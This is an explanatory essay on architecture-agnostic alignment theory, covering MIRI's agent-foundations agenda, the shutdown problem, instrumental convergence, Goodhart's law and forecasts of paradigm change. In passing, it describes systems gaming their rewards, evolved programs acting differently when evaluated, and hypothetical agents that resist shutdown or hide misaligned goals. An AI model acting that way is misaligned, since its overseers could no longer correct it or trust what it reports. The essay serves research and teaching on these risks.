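# Architecture-agnostic alignment theory as a deliberate research strategy

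## What does it mean for alignment theory not to depend on current methods?

Architecture-agnostic alignment theory is a branch of AI safety research in which researchers look for claims about advanced AI that would stay true whether the system was a larger version of today's language models, something closer to a brain, or a design nobody has thought of yet. Most safety researchers instead study the systems that companies are building now. "Method-independent theory" is a plainer name, since the claims are meant to hold regardless of the training method as well as the architecture, which is the layout of the network.

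Some researchers deliberately develop alignment theory that doesn't depend on current AI methods. They expect those methods to change, and they expect any system produced by strong enough optimization to eventually pursue goals consistently.

### Basic concepts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines alignment as an AI system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that fit what people intend and value. It leaves open whether the developer's, the user's or society's intentions count. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) has a narrower definition, in which a smarter-than-human system is aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Unlike the 2026 definition, this one assumes that the system has and pursues goals. Much of the disagreement about method-independent theory is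 about this assumption.

A policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action, given what it has observed so far. In a language model, the policy is the trained network, and the actions are pieces of text. A reward is a number that the training process attaches to behaviour, and it is higher for behaviour the designers want more of. A utility function attaches a number to every possible outcome of an action. In the textbook picture, an agent with a utility function picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

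Rewards, which are part of the training process, are easily confused with the utility function that the trained system may have. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a policy to grab a ball with a claw, using rewards from people who watched through a camera. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and was rewarded as one. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route that the designers did not intend. But it does not follow that the policy had a utility function that included reward, or any utility function at all, because a policy can get a lot of reward in training without trying to get it.

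Developers build current systems in stages, starting with pretraining. They show a network billions or trillions of examples, which for a language model are mostly human writing, and adjust its internal numbers (the weights) so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Nobody specifies anything for the network to achieve in the world during pretraining. The result is a base model, which continues a text roughly as a person might have.

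In reinforcement learning, the system tries something, the attempt receives a score, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects people's preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the score comes from an objective check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its test. Training that rewards a whole attempt by its final result is called outcome-based reinforcement learning, and developers rely on it to train reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. While pretraining favours what a person would have written next, outcome-based training favours whatever works, which can include methods no person would have used.

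Instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals favour the same intermediate ones, is also older than any of these techniques. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow lists the usual candidates as self-preservation, keeping one's present desires, self-improvement and acquiring resources. A machine built to cure a disease and a machine built to win at chess would both do better with more computing power and worse if somebody switched them off. Soares and Fallenstein saw no reason to expect an artificial agent to have a human lust for power. They still concluded that most goals would put a superintelligent agent at odds with people, because nearly every goal is easier to achieve with more resources and people are using those resources.

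As Gallow points out, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher most closely associated with the instrumental convergence thesis, thinks we may have no idea what a superintelligence would want and still know a fair amount about what it would do to get it. This appeals to anyone who wants theory to outlast current methods, because the claim is not specific to neural networks. The claim could also be false, and Gallow uses decision theory to test whether it holds for an agent whose desires are picked at random.

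### Degrees of independence

A piece of alignment research can depend on current methods a lot, a little or hardly at all.

Some results concern a single model. Ngo and colleagues asked gpt-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, a set of questions about its own architecture and training, and it answered 85 per cent of them correctly without worked examples. Earlier researchers had asked earlier models such questions, with inconclusive results. The 85 per cent figure is precise, and anyone with access to the model could have checked it, but it describes only one model from 2023.

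A claim about deep learning applies more widely, to every large neural network that developers train in roughly the present way. Ngo and colleagues' main argument is a claim of this kind. They assume that developers pretrain one large network and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. They argue that this combination encourages reward hacking that exploits knowledge of how supervisors check the network's behavior, internal goals that differ from the intended ones, and power-seeking in the service of those goals. They wrote partly because earlier authors had mostly made the case abstractly, without tying it to modern machine learning. Their argument would still hold if one network design replaced another. It depends more on other assumptions, such as that training stops before deployment begins. They did not cover systems that plan with an explicit model of the world, though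 they expected a similar analysis to apply.

Some claims are wider still and apply to anything that selection or learning produces, whether through gradient descent (the repeated small adjustment of weights that trains a neural network), evolution, or a search through computer programs. Reward hacking belongs at this level because it occurs in systems that have almost nothing else in common. Soares and Fallenstein describe two engineers who used a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds candidate designs and keeps the best, to make an oscillator. The algorithm produced a circuit that used the tracks on the motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Ngo and colleagues mention digital organisms from 2001 that evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stopped the unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and then resumed it. Neither case involves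 a language model or human feedback, but both resemble the case of the claw and the ball.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, describes a more general version of the worry. A search over a space rich enough to contain agents may find something that is itself an optimizer. The optimizer's aim may not exactly match the aim of the search, and it would then have an incentive to appear as though it did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can and cannot learn from its data, as a contribution to alignment on similar grounds. A model can do well on its training objective and still act unsafely elsewhere, for example because the inputs have shifted or because an adversary has supplied the worst possible prompt. AISI looks to theory for early signs of such failures and for proofs that some are unavoidable.

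Other claims and questions apply to anything that pursues goals under uncertainty, however it came to exist. One example is the shutdown problem, which Soares and Fallenstein discuss. The task is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, but give it no incentive to prevent or cause the press. Ordinary preferences fail because an agent that can achieve more by running than by stopping has a reason to prevent the press. Adding a bonus for shutting down gives the agent a reason to get the button pressed if the bonus is too large. One proposal, utility indifference, tries to balance the two incentives exactly, but Soares and Fallenstein considered it only a partial solution. The problem and the difficulties in solving it can be described without knowing how the agent is built.

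The less a theory is tied to any particular method, the greater the risk that it describes something nobody ever builds. A theorem about goal-pursuers, for example, applies to a language model only to the extent that the model pursues goals, which researchers have to establish by other means. No such check is needed for a theorem about learned systems, because a language model is one.

The term "architecture-agnostic" is ambiguous about how general a theory is. It can mean that the theory does not depend on the network design, so its claims would still hold if developers gave up the transformer, the design behind most current general-purpose models. It can mean that the theory does not depend on the training method, so its claims hold for both imitation and trial and error. Or it can mean that the theory does not depend on the whole paradigm, the broad family of methods that produces the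 leading systems of a period.

Work that departs from current methods isn't always agnostic, either. Arb Research's review of technical safety work in the year to November 2025 lists an agenda called High-Actuation Spaces, whose premise is that later AI may run on a different physical or computational basis, in which case today's tools for reading a network's internals would not carry over. The researchers look for a description of goals that would hold on any basis. The review also lists work on brainlike AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system at or above human level on nearly all cognitive tasks). That work doesn't rely on current methods, but it relies heavily on a guess that future AI will use a variant of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet.

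### Prosaic alignment and agent foundations

People usually contrast method-independent theory with prosaic alignment, though the distinction is less clear than it sounds. The term comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2016 described "prosaic AGI" as a system that can replicate human behaviour even though its builders discovered no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. They would have built it with known techniques, most likely reinforcement learning, and a great deal of computation. Prosaic alignment is research on how to align such a system, and Christiano thought it should probably be the field's largest focus.

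The research he meant does not depend on the details of today's networks. He remarked that the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on most of what one would learn by building such a system, and he listed model architectures first among those details. He wanted an approach that would work however the details turned out. Even in the extreme case where each possible design needed a completely different approach, knowing the design in advance would speed up the work by at most one divided by the probability of the most likely design. If that probability is one in four, the speedup is at most a factor of four.

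Prosaic alignment in Christiano's sense is therefore architecture-agnostic about network design, but it takes the paradigm for granted. Many people now use "prosaic" for any empirical work on current models. Work that is prosaic in this broader sense is much further from method-independent theory, though part of that gap is just the one between experiment and theory.

Agent foundations, the main programme of method-independent theory, takes less for granted. Soares and Fallenstein wrote an early agenda for it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation. *Embedded Agency* explains the subject through two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He acts on the game only through the controller and observes it only on the screen. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. He can choose simply by comparing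 the available inputs and taking the one that leads to the most reward. The best-known example from the mathematical theory of such agents is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, which considers every environment that a computer could simulate and picks actions with high expected reward across all of them. No computer could run AIXI itself, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

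Emmy is playing real life. She is part of the world she wants to change and smaller than it, and she consists of the same material, so that she can alter herself and other things can alter her. The theory that fits Alexei breaks down for her, and agent foundations is the attempt to find one that fits. The survey divides the work into four connected problems:

- Decision theory, in this setting, is about what it means to choose when the choice is one more fact about the world. Suppose Emmy may take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. To compare the options she needs the expected value of taking the five, given that she takes it. She has assigned that event a probability of zero, so the calculation divides by zero.
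- Embedded world-models are about reasoning when the true world is too large to fit in the agent's head, even as one hypothesis among others.
- Robust delegation is about passing one's goals to a successor more intelligent than oneself. The people who build advanced AI are in the same position.
- Subsystem alignment is about optimizers that arise inside the agent, on purpose or by accident, and work toward something else.

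Arb Research describes the programme as an effort to clarify and formalize notions such as agency, optimization and abstraction that plans for aligning a superintelligence might need. The field is still active, with entries as recent as August 2026 on the LessWrong forum's index page for *agent foundations*.

*Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) shows how far practitioners take this independence. Altair argues that agency, like computation, is substrate-independent, meaning it is the same thing whatever carries it out. On this view, experiments on existing models are irrelevant, and those models don't display agency anyway. Altair also admits that the field is unsure which substrate-independent thing it is studying. A critic replying under the essay objects that people and current models are both somewhat agentic, and asks why anyone should trust a theory about far more powerful agents if it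 tells us nothing about either. The objection doesn't affect the shutdown problem as mathematics, but it suggests that getting from a mathematical solution to a safer machine would take much more work.

### The argument for building the theory now

Laid out in steps, the defence of this kind of research runs as follows.

1. AI methods will change before the dangerous systems arrive.
2. Strong optimization yields coherent agents whatever the method. A coherent agent is a system whose choices fit together as the pursuit of one consistent set of preferences.
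3. Researchers can build theory about such agents now, and it will help to align them.
4. So some researchers should build it now.

If Christiano was right that most details hardly matter for alignment, methods could change every year without affecting the argument. Premise 1 therefore requires changes that alter the alignment problem itself. Steven Byrnes argues for something like this in *Foom & Doom 2*, where he says that the classic expectation of scheming by default applies much more to future AIs than to today's. When a current language model produces something skilful, he says, it is almost always because a person would have produced it too.

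The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which defenders often support with coherence theorems (mathematical results that connect consistent choice with maximizing expected utility). If premise 2 holds for every method, it holds for the current one, so theory about coherent agents would be relevant even if methods never changed again. Premise 1 would still be a reason not to rely on experiments with present models alone.

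Premise 3 claims that the theory is within reach and that it will be useful. Soares and Fallenstein believed that building an aligned system requires theory that building a misaligned one does not, so ordinary progress in AI might never supply it. They accepted that early work might prove irrelevant, but judged that making no preparations was the larger risk. They needed to conclude only that "some researchers" should do this work, which could mean a dozen people or half the field.

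Someone could accept premise 2 but reject premise 3. They might expect powerful AI systems to be coherent, and dangerous for that reason, but doubt that theorems about idealized agents will make those systems safer. An experiment in which a language model resists shutdown might support premise 2, but it would not show that any theory helps to prevent such resistance.

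## Why did researchers choose to work this way?

In 2014 nobody had a smarter-than-human system to study, or even a design for one. Soares and Fallenstein therefore split the problem into two questions: what exactly the system is supposed to do, and why anyone should expect that particular system to do it. The second question has to wait until somebody builds the system, but they thought researchers could start on the first immediately.

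Soares and Fallenstein wanted to give general intelligence the kind of foundation that Claude Shannon had given computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. Poe argued that no machine could do so, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. The Turk was indeed a hoax, but in 1950 Shannon described how a computer could play perfect chess. It would trace every move and every reply to the end of the game, then work backwards to find the best move now. The full search is far too long for any real computer. Even so, search trees and backtracking became the basic tools of practical chess programs, and Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be hard to justify trusting a program's shortcuts without them.

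### Problems that computing power would not solve

*MIRI's Approach* (Soares, 2015) explains how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) picked its problems. MIRI's researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve if the task were much easier, for example if they had enormous computing power and a very simple goal.

Soares's example is a computer the size of Jupiter that has to make as much diamond as possible. The goal is easy to define, since diamond is carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Soares compared this with a task that researchers do know how to solve by brute force. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. An algorithm could treat every computer program up to some length as a guess about how the box works. It would discard the guesses that didn't match what it had seen, give more weight to the simpler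 ones that remained, and choose the answers they predicted would score well. It wouldn't need to understand the guesses, because it would use only the scores they predict.

This doesn't work for diamond, because there is no box to supply a score. The program has to find the diamond in its own model of the world. Nobody knew how to write a program that could pick out carbon atoms in such a model, or keep track of them after learning that atoms are made of smaller particles. Soares concluded that an idea was missing, and that it would be useful whatever architecture the first advanced systems had. He pointed to probability theory, which helps people analyse many programs that handle uncertainty, although none of them reasons perfectly.

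A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *infinite data compute arguments in alignment* calls this strategy problem relaxation. Removing a constraint can't make a problem harder, since any solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one. For example, if nobody could build the diamond-maker with unlimited computing power, an ordinary computer wouldn't be enough either.

Several readers of *MIRI's Approach* doubted that this led researchers to the right problems. One suggested that the puzzle about carbon atoms arises only if you imagine a system with a single true model of the world. A system with limited computing power would instead switch between several rough models. Its designers would still have to ensure that "carbon" meant the same thing in each model, but anyone building a general AI would face that problem, and machine-learning experiments seemed the best way to solve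 it. If this is right, the problem doesn't meet one of MIRI's own criteria, which excluded problems that ordinary AI research would solve anyway.

Another reader, Jacob Cannell, objected that machine learning advances through approximation and experiment, much as computer graphics does. Soares replied with the example of 1970s expert systems, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. Their builders could have said the world was too messy for anything more principled, he argued, and Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic reasoning would have proved them wrong. Cannell answered that Pearl's methods had replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing them in most others.

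During this exchange, Soares tried to work out whether Cannell was predicting that a future programmer would say nobody knew how the system modelled the world, because it was just a big neural network that had trained for a long time. By 2023, Soares was describing the actual field in similar terms. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he wrote that modern AI engineering consists of training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, and that most people in the field no longer try to understand minds.

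MIRI also cited precedents for its approach. Soares (2015), in *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda*, compared its work with Butler Lampson's early research on covert channels, which let a program leak information through something never meant to carry messages, such as how busy it keeps the processor. Lampson studied toy models of these channels two decades before anyone saw one in the wild. The post also mentions quantum algorithms, which researchers designed long before anyone had a large quantum computer. But MIRI knew much less about the machines its theory was for than Lampson, who already had computers to study, or the quantum researchers, who knew the physics that determines what a quantum computer can do. *MIRI's Approach* adds Turing and Church on computation and Kolmogorov on probability. Because all these examples are successes, they show that theory can come before practice,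 but not how often it does.

MIRI also looked for problems that few other people were studying and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. Soares and Fallenstein called program verification crucial for reliable software, but left it out of their agenda because plenty of people were already working on it. They expected that an AI could safely take over computer vision research, since an AI with almost any goal has a reason to see better, but an AI with the wrong goals has no such reason to correct them. These criteria were meant to show where a few extra researchers would be most useful.

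### The rocket analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the case by analogy in "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue MIRI published in 2018. It takes place in a world where people have learned to build aircraft and simple rockets by trial and error but not discovered Newton's laws or calculus. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, is worried that if people point a rocket at the Moon and launch it, it will end up somewhere else. Alfonso mistakenly thinks her institute is worried about malevolent spaceplanes.

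Beth's colleagues study questions such as how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps circling the Earth. Nobody intends to reach the Moon by cannon, but anyone who can't explain how a cannonball could stay in orbit isn't ready to plot a course for a rocket. The cannonball stands for the simplified agents in MIRI's theory, which nobody intended to build either.

MIRI had already based a 2015 essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, on an earlier draft of the dialogue. The essay distinguishes getting a rocket safely off the Earth from choosing where it should land, and treats alignment as a third problem, how to make the rocket arrive there. For AI, this means that neither a more reliable system nor agreement about what it should do would be enough.

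The analogy explains well what MIRI thought it was doing, but it isn't much evidence that MIRI was right. We know there were laws of motion for Beth to discover, and that they fit on a page, but nobody knows whether intelligence has laws like that. Some readers also noticed that the dialogue never explains why the theory has to come first. Engineers could launch a few rockets and learn from how they missed.

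Soares argued in *AI as a science* that an AI that could really take power would be in a situation it had never faced in testing, and that if it misused that power, people might not get another try. He imagined a country that wants to know whether Bob would make a safe dictator. Its people could let him play dictator of his town and watch what he does, but his neighbours could still beat him up if he misbehaved. To predict what he would do with a real army, they would need a theory of how Bob thinks. Soares warned that such a theory could also fail on its first real test. Newtonian mechanics made excellent predictions for a very long time, but someone who used it to send cargo to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss the target.

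### Definitions that hold up under pressure

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a more direct argument in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He began with a simple plan for alignment, in which people label what an AI does as good or bad, and developers train it to do more of what people label good. He saw two problems with this plan. First, people sometimes label bad things as good, so training favours whatever looks good to them. Second, even if the labels were perfect, the AI might learn a goal that matches them during training but differs from them elsewhere. For example, evolution selected humans for having children, but humans invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving.

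Either problem might be tolerable if the AI were only roughly optimizing for the wrong thing. Wentworth was concerned about optimization pressure, which is how strongly a search or training process selects for high scores on some measure. He told a story in which Soviet planners rewarded a nail factory for the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded it for weight instead, it made lumps of steel. The story illustrates Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good guide to what you want once people start optimizing for it.

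Wentworth disagreed with the many people who conclude that any measure will fail if you push on it hard enough, and gave an example from electronics. An engineer worries that a device might leak secret signals by radio, so she makes sure the radio signal has zero correlation with them. An eavesdropper can still recover some of the secret by using more complicated statistics. If the engineer had made sure that the two signals had zero mutual information, the eavesdropper could have learned nothing from the radio.

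A small example shows the difference. Suppose that the secret signal X is −1, 0 or 1, each with a probability of one third, and that the device leaks its square, Y = X². Two signals are uncorrelated when their covariance is zero:

Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X] × E[Y]

Here E means the average value. The average of X is 0, because −1 and 1 cancel out. XY is X³, which equals X for all three values, so its average is also 0. The average of Y is 2/3. The covariance is therefore 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0, and a test based on correlation would find no leak.

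But the radio signal leaks information about X. If the eavesdropper hears Y = 0, he knows that X is 0. If he hears Y = 1, he knows that X is −1 or 1. The signal raises his chance of guessing X correctly from one in three to two in three.

Mutual information measures how much his uncertainty falls, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Before he hears anything, his uncertainty about X is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. One time in three he hears 0 and has no uncertainty left. Two times in three he hears 1 and has two equally likely options, which is one bit. On average, he is left with 2/3 of a bit. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.92 bits, so more than half of the secret has leaked.

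Correlation detects only the part of a relationship that follows a straight line. Mutual information is zero only if hearing Y never changes the probabilities of X. When it is zero, the eavesdropper can't learn anything about X from Y, however clever he is.

Wentworth called a definition like this a "True Name", meaning a mathematical formulation that still works as intended under a lot of optimization pressure. He wanted to find one for human values, or for a substitute such as an AI's willingness to accept correction. He also wanted to be able to inspect a trained system for an optimizer with the wrong goal. To do that, researchers would need to know what optimizers and goals are, so a practical worry about training leads to the abstract questions of agent foundations.

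The radio example shows that some concepts have True Names, but not that "goal" or "human values" has one, and Wentworth cautioned that human values might not. The guarantee also covers only the signals that the engineer thought of. If the device leaks through its power supply, zero mutual information over the radio won't keep the secret safe. So even with a correct definition, researchers would still have to check that it covers everything important about a real machine.

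Wentworth accepted that people sometimes succeed without a True Name. Competition and reputation led people to make good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets, and people could see that one-time pads (codes that use a random key only once) were secure before anyone proved it. But people also repeatedly got markets and encryption badly wrong. Wentworth thought alignment was riskier because its failures look fine at first.

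Part of Wentworth's argument would hold if advanced AI systems never became coherent agents. A training process that selects strongly for what looks good can produce bad behaviour whether or not the trained system has goals. The other problem he describes, in which the AI learns the wrong goal, becomes severe only if the AI then optimizes hard for that goal.

### How the theory was supposed to help

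People who thought the theory was worth having sometimes disagreed about how it would make AI safer. MIRI called much of its agenda "highly reliable agent designs". In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted the arguments for this work into four cases and collected objections to each, but did not try to decide which side was right.

The weakest claim, which Rice and Manheim call incidental utility, is that the research happens to be useful. Wei Dai, for example, argued that decision theory could help people understand how an AI with flawed decision-making might fail. He did not claim that it was more important than other safety research. One objection is that the same insights could help people build more powerful AI sooner. Dai gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.

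The other three cases are much more ambitious. Each is an argument that this is the most important kind of safety research, and that nobody can align a smarter-than-human AI without it.

According to the deconfusion argument, researchers need to become less confused about agency, even if they never arrive at an exact theory. For example, understanding what it means for an agent to consider an action it won't take might help someone deal with many different failures. One reply is that machine learning research also makes people less confused. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that an inexact theory isn't enough, because too many steps of reasoning separate it from a working system and each step can go wrong.

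The precise specification case requires a theory exact enough for people to build at least one advanced agent from the ground up and understand how it works. Abram Demski, then at MIRI, thought this would eventually be possible. Shah doubted that MIRI would ever have such a theory, and Paul Christiano expected the details of good reasoning to be messy. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, pointed out that AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. An exact theory might similarly require too much of any system people could build.

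Prediction requires an even stronger theory, one that people could use to predict roughly how any AI system will behave, including one that nobody understands from the inside. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for this goal, though critics sometimes assumed it was MIRI's. They did find that Wentworth was aiming for it. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which adds nothing to the underlying laws of physics but lets people predict things they could never work out from those laws directly. The objections to precise specification apply here too, and they are harder to answer because the theory has to work for every system.

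The theory has to do different things in the four cases. If people build an AI according to the theory, the theory doesn't need to describe AIs built in other ways. This was close to the original plan. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to find an agent architecture that would reliably pursue its objectives, and *MIRI's Approach* assumed that a highly reliable AI would need at least some parts that people had built from scratch. But companies now produce their leading systems by training neural networks. Unless they change their methods, a design for another kind of agent won't help much, and the theory would have to help people understand or predict trained networks instead.

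### How deliberate was the choice?

The published texts suggest that MIRI's researchers knew they were studying idealizations. Soares pointed out that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion, did not search the full game tree, and that DeepMind was not trying to build AIXI. Soares and Fallenstein also considered that superintelligence might come from poorly understood methods that happened to work, though they doubted that people could align such a system.

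But the choice also suited the people who made it. MIRI hired for skill in mathematics and computer science, and in 2015 it had only three researchers. When they looked for problems they could make progress on, they naturally found mathematical ones. They often modelled agents as programs that search for proofs, because they could say something exact about such programs. Some outsiders took these models as a prediction of what advanced AI would look like.

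In 2024, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan listed the reasons he remembered hearing in 2017 and 2018 for treating the products of reinforcement learning as optimal agents. The main one he heard from people at MIRI was that they would be very confused if they couldn't reason even about optimal agents, so they should solve that problem first. Soares and Fallenstein made much the same argument with the example of chess. Others told him that optimal agents were a better guide to powerful future AI than the weak systems of the day. Chan thought this had become harder to defend since OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019.

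Some of the reasons Chan listed came from the AI of the time. The most celebrated systems of the mid-2010s included DQN, which learned to play Atari games, and the Go program AlphaGo. Both had a component that looked for actions with a high learned value, and many people expected future AI to plan ahead using a learned model of the world. Pioneers of reinforcement learning also often described their algorithms as maximizers. So a theory meant to hold for any method seemed plausible partly because of the methods popular at the time. Chan also blamed the vocabulary, since it is easy to mix up "optimized for" and "optimal for" in conversation.

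He thought many people had treated the thing they were studying as if it were the thing they cared about. Soares and Fallenstein do something similar in their 2014 agenda. They present ideal agents as tools for thinking, but they also predict that real superintelligent agents would, by default, have incentives to take resources from people. Their chess analogy supports using ideal agents as tools, but not the prediction. A game tree helps people write a chess program, but it doesn't show that any particular program plays like a perfect player. To make predictions about real systems, Soares and Fallenstein also needed the premise that strong optimization produces coherent agents.

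Chan gave this account during an argument about how badly alignment researchers had misunderstood reinforcement learning, recalling conversations from about seven years earlier. His memory of MIRI's main reason matches what MIRI published. The other motives are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly his recollection.

Soares later gave up part of the original plan. In *AI as a science* he wrote that he no longer thought people could finish the alignment work before powerful AI arrived without an uncharacteristically impressive theoretical breakthrough. He expected most research that helps people steer AI to also help them make it more powerful, and he expected the gains in power to come first. He now recommended stopping AI development and looking for other routes to a good future, such as uploading human minds to computers. But he still thought humanity had little chance of aligning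 smarter-than-human AI without a science of how artificial minds work, and believed that people studying the insides of today's neural networks were helping to lay the foundations for one.

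## How often do AI methods change, and which changes matter for alignment?

The case for method-independent theory starts from the premise that AI methods will change before dangerous systems arrive. They have changed before. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a small network that adjusted the strength of its connections with experience. By 1971 most AI researchers preferred to write rules by hand. Networks later came back, and companies now build every large language model from layers of units much like Rosenblatt's. This history comes from *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), published by the AI publication Transformer.

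The dates in this table are rough, because old methods stay in use long after they stop leading the field.

| Period | What led the field | Where a system's behaviour came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s–1980s | Symbolic AI | Rules that people wrote by hand |
| 1990s–2000s | Statistical learning | Patterns in data, described by features that people chose |
| From 2012 | Deep learning | Patterns in data, including features that the network learned |
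| About 2013–2019 | Game-playing reinforcement learning | Trial and error, guided by a score |
| From about 2020 | Large language models | Imitation of human text, then adjustment to human preferences |
| From 2024 | Reasoning models | Imitation of human text, then much more trial and error |

A lot also stayed the same. Researchers have trained neural networks by gradient descent since the 1980s. Policy-gradient learning, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it, goes back at least to a 1992 algorithm called REINFORCE. Nearly all leading language models have used the transformer design since researchers at Google introduced it in 2017.

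*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the history of AI methods to an evolutionary tree. If the first AGI isn't a language model, it will still share an ancestor with language models, whether recent or distant. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning but not language models. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Most alignment research could remain useful even if one of them is right, so the number of changes in AI methods doesn't by itself show how much of that research will become obsolete.

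### Which changes altered the alignment problem?

The move from written rules to learning mattered for alignment. In the 1970s researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. Anyone could read the rules and see how the program had reached a diagnosis, which nobody can do with a trained network. Nobody writes down the network's goals either, so designers can influence them only indirectly, through data and rewards.

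Deep learning made systems harder to inspect, because networks learned their own features. But people still used it mostly to fit labelled data, as they had used earlier statistical methods, so deep learning was at first mainly a change in engineering. The move from older language networks to the transformer was also mainly an engineering change at first.

Game-playing systems were a bigger change because they took actions and could exploit the score that guided them. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents steered boats in a racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The agents drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

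Language models changed the alignment problem again, probably for the better. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who runs Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that a model trained on a huge sample of human writing picks up roughly normal human values, which developers can then adjust. He thinks the field may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising these models before systems that learn everything from reward. Reasoning models partly reverse this change, since developers again reward any behaviour that gets results.

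Of the five changes in the table, three clearly altered the alignment problem: the shifts from rules to learning, from fitting data to trial and error, and from trial and error to imitation. This supports the premise, but it's awkward for the people who relied on it, because the last shift moved the field away from the reward-maximizing agents that their theory described best.

Some researchers would count fewer changes. Paul Christiano wrote in 2023 that the basic paradigm had gone more than ten years with essentially no change that mattered for alignment. Steven Byrnes finds this baffling. In *Foom & Doom 2* he compares language models with MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program that mastered board games and Atari games by planning with a model it had learned. Both use machine learning, but he thinks they are wildly different from an alignment perspective.

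Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Byrnes that the two can be very different in this way. But he expects many of the techniques he works on to transfer, including learning from human feedback, interpretability (reading what goes on inside a network) and control (limiting the harm a model could do if misaligned). He also expects any return to MuZero's approach to be gradual, with language models as a component of the new systems.

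Byrnes asks whether a new kind of system would be more dangerous if nobody did anything to make it safer, while Greenblatt mostly asks whether today's remedies would still work on it. A change could make systems much more dangerous even though the remedies still worked, in which case research on current models would still be useful.

Learning from human preferences is a remedy that did survive. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which they preferred. They trained a network to predict the answers, then used its predictions as the reward. This work produced the claw that only seemed to grasp the ball. Five years later OpenAI used the same basic method to train ChatGPT, and the method still had the weakness that the claw revealed.

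But the simulated robot started with random movements, so it had to learn everything from the reward. A language model can already do a great deal before this training, and the reward only makes some of its habits more common than others. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained state. According to Byrnes, if they optimize hard for the learned reward instead, the model produces strange, useless outputs that score well. He argues that a system whose abilities came entirely from reward would need that stronger optimization to do anything impressive. So the success of preference learning with chatbots is only weak evidence that it would make such a system safe.

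### How long might a paradigm last?

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that something replaces the current paradigm. The chance that the paradigm survives for *n* years is

P(survives *n* years) = (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

This gives 0.86 for three years and 0.60 for ten. The chance that methods will change before dangerous systems arrive is therefore 14 per cent if those systems are three years away and 40 per cent if they are ten years away, so the argument from changing methods is weaker for people who expect dangerous AI sooner.

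The 5 per cent figure is an illustration, but it isn't far from the historical rate. Three changes in about seventy years mattered for alignment, or roughly 4 per cent a year. But two of the three came after 2012, and one change every seven years is about 14 per cent a year. Three changes are too few to show which rate is the better estimate.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses Lindy's law instead, a rule of thumb according to which something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The post takes the transformer to be nine years old and modern deep learning to be sixteen. A formula that matches its estimates is

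P(survives *t* more years) = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

where *a* is the paradigm's present age. For the transformer, the chance of surviving three more years is 9/12, or 0.75. The post accordingly puts the chance of an equally important advance within three years at 25 per cent. For an advance as important as deep learning, it gives the same chance within about five years.

| Assumption | Survives 3 years | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years |
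|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent chance of replacement each year | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| One replacement every seven years | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Lindy's law, nine-year-old paradigm | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
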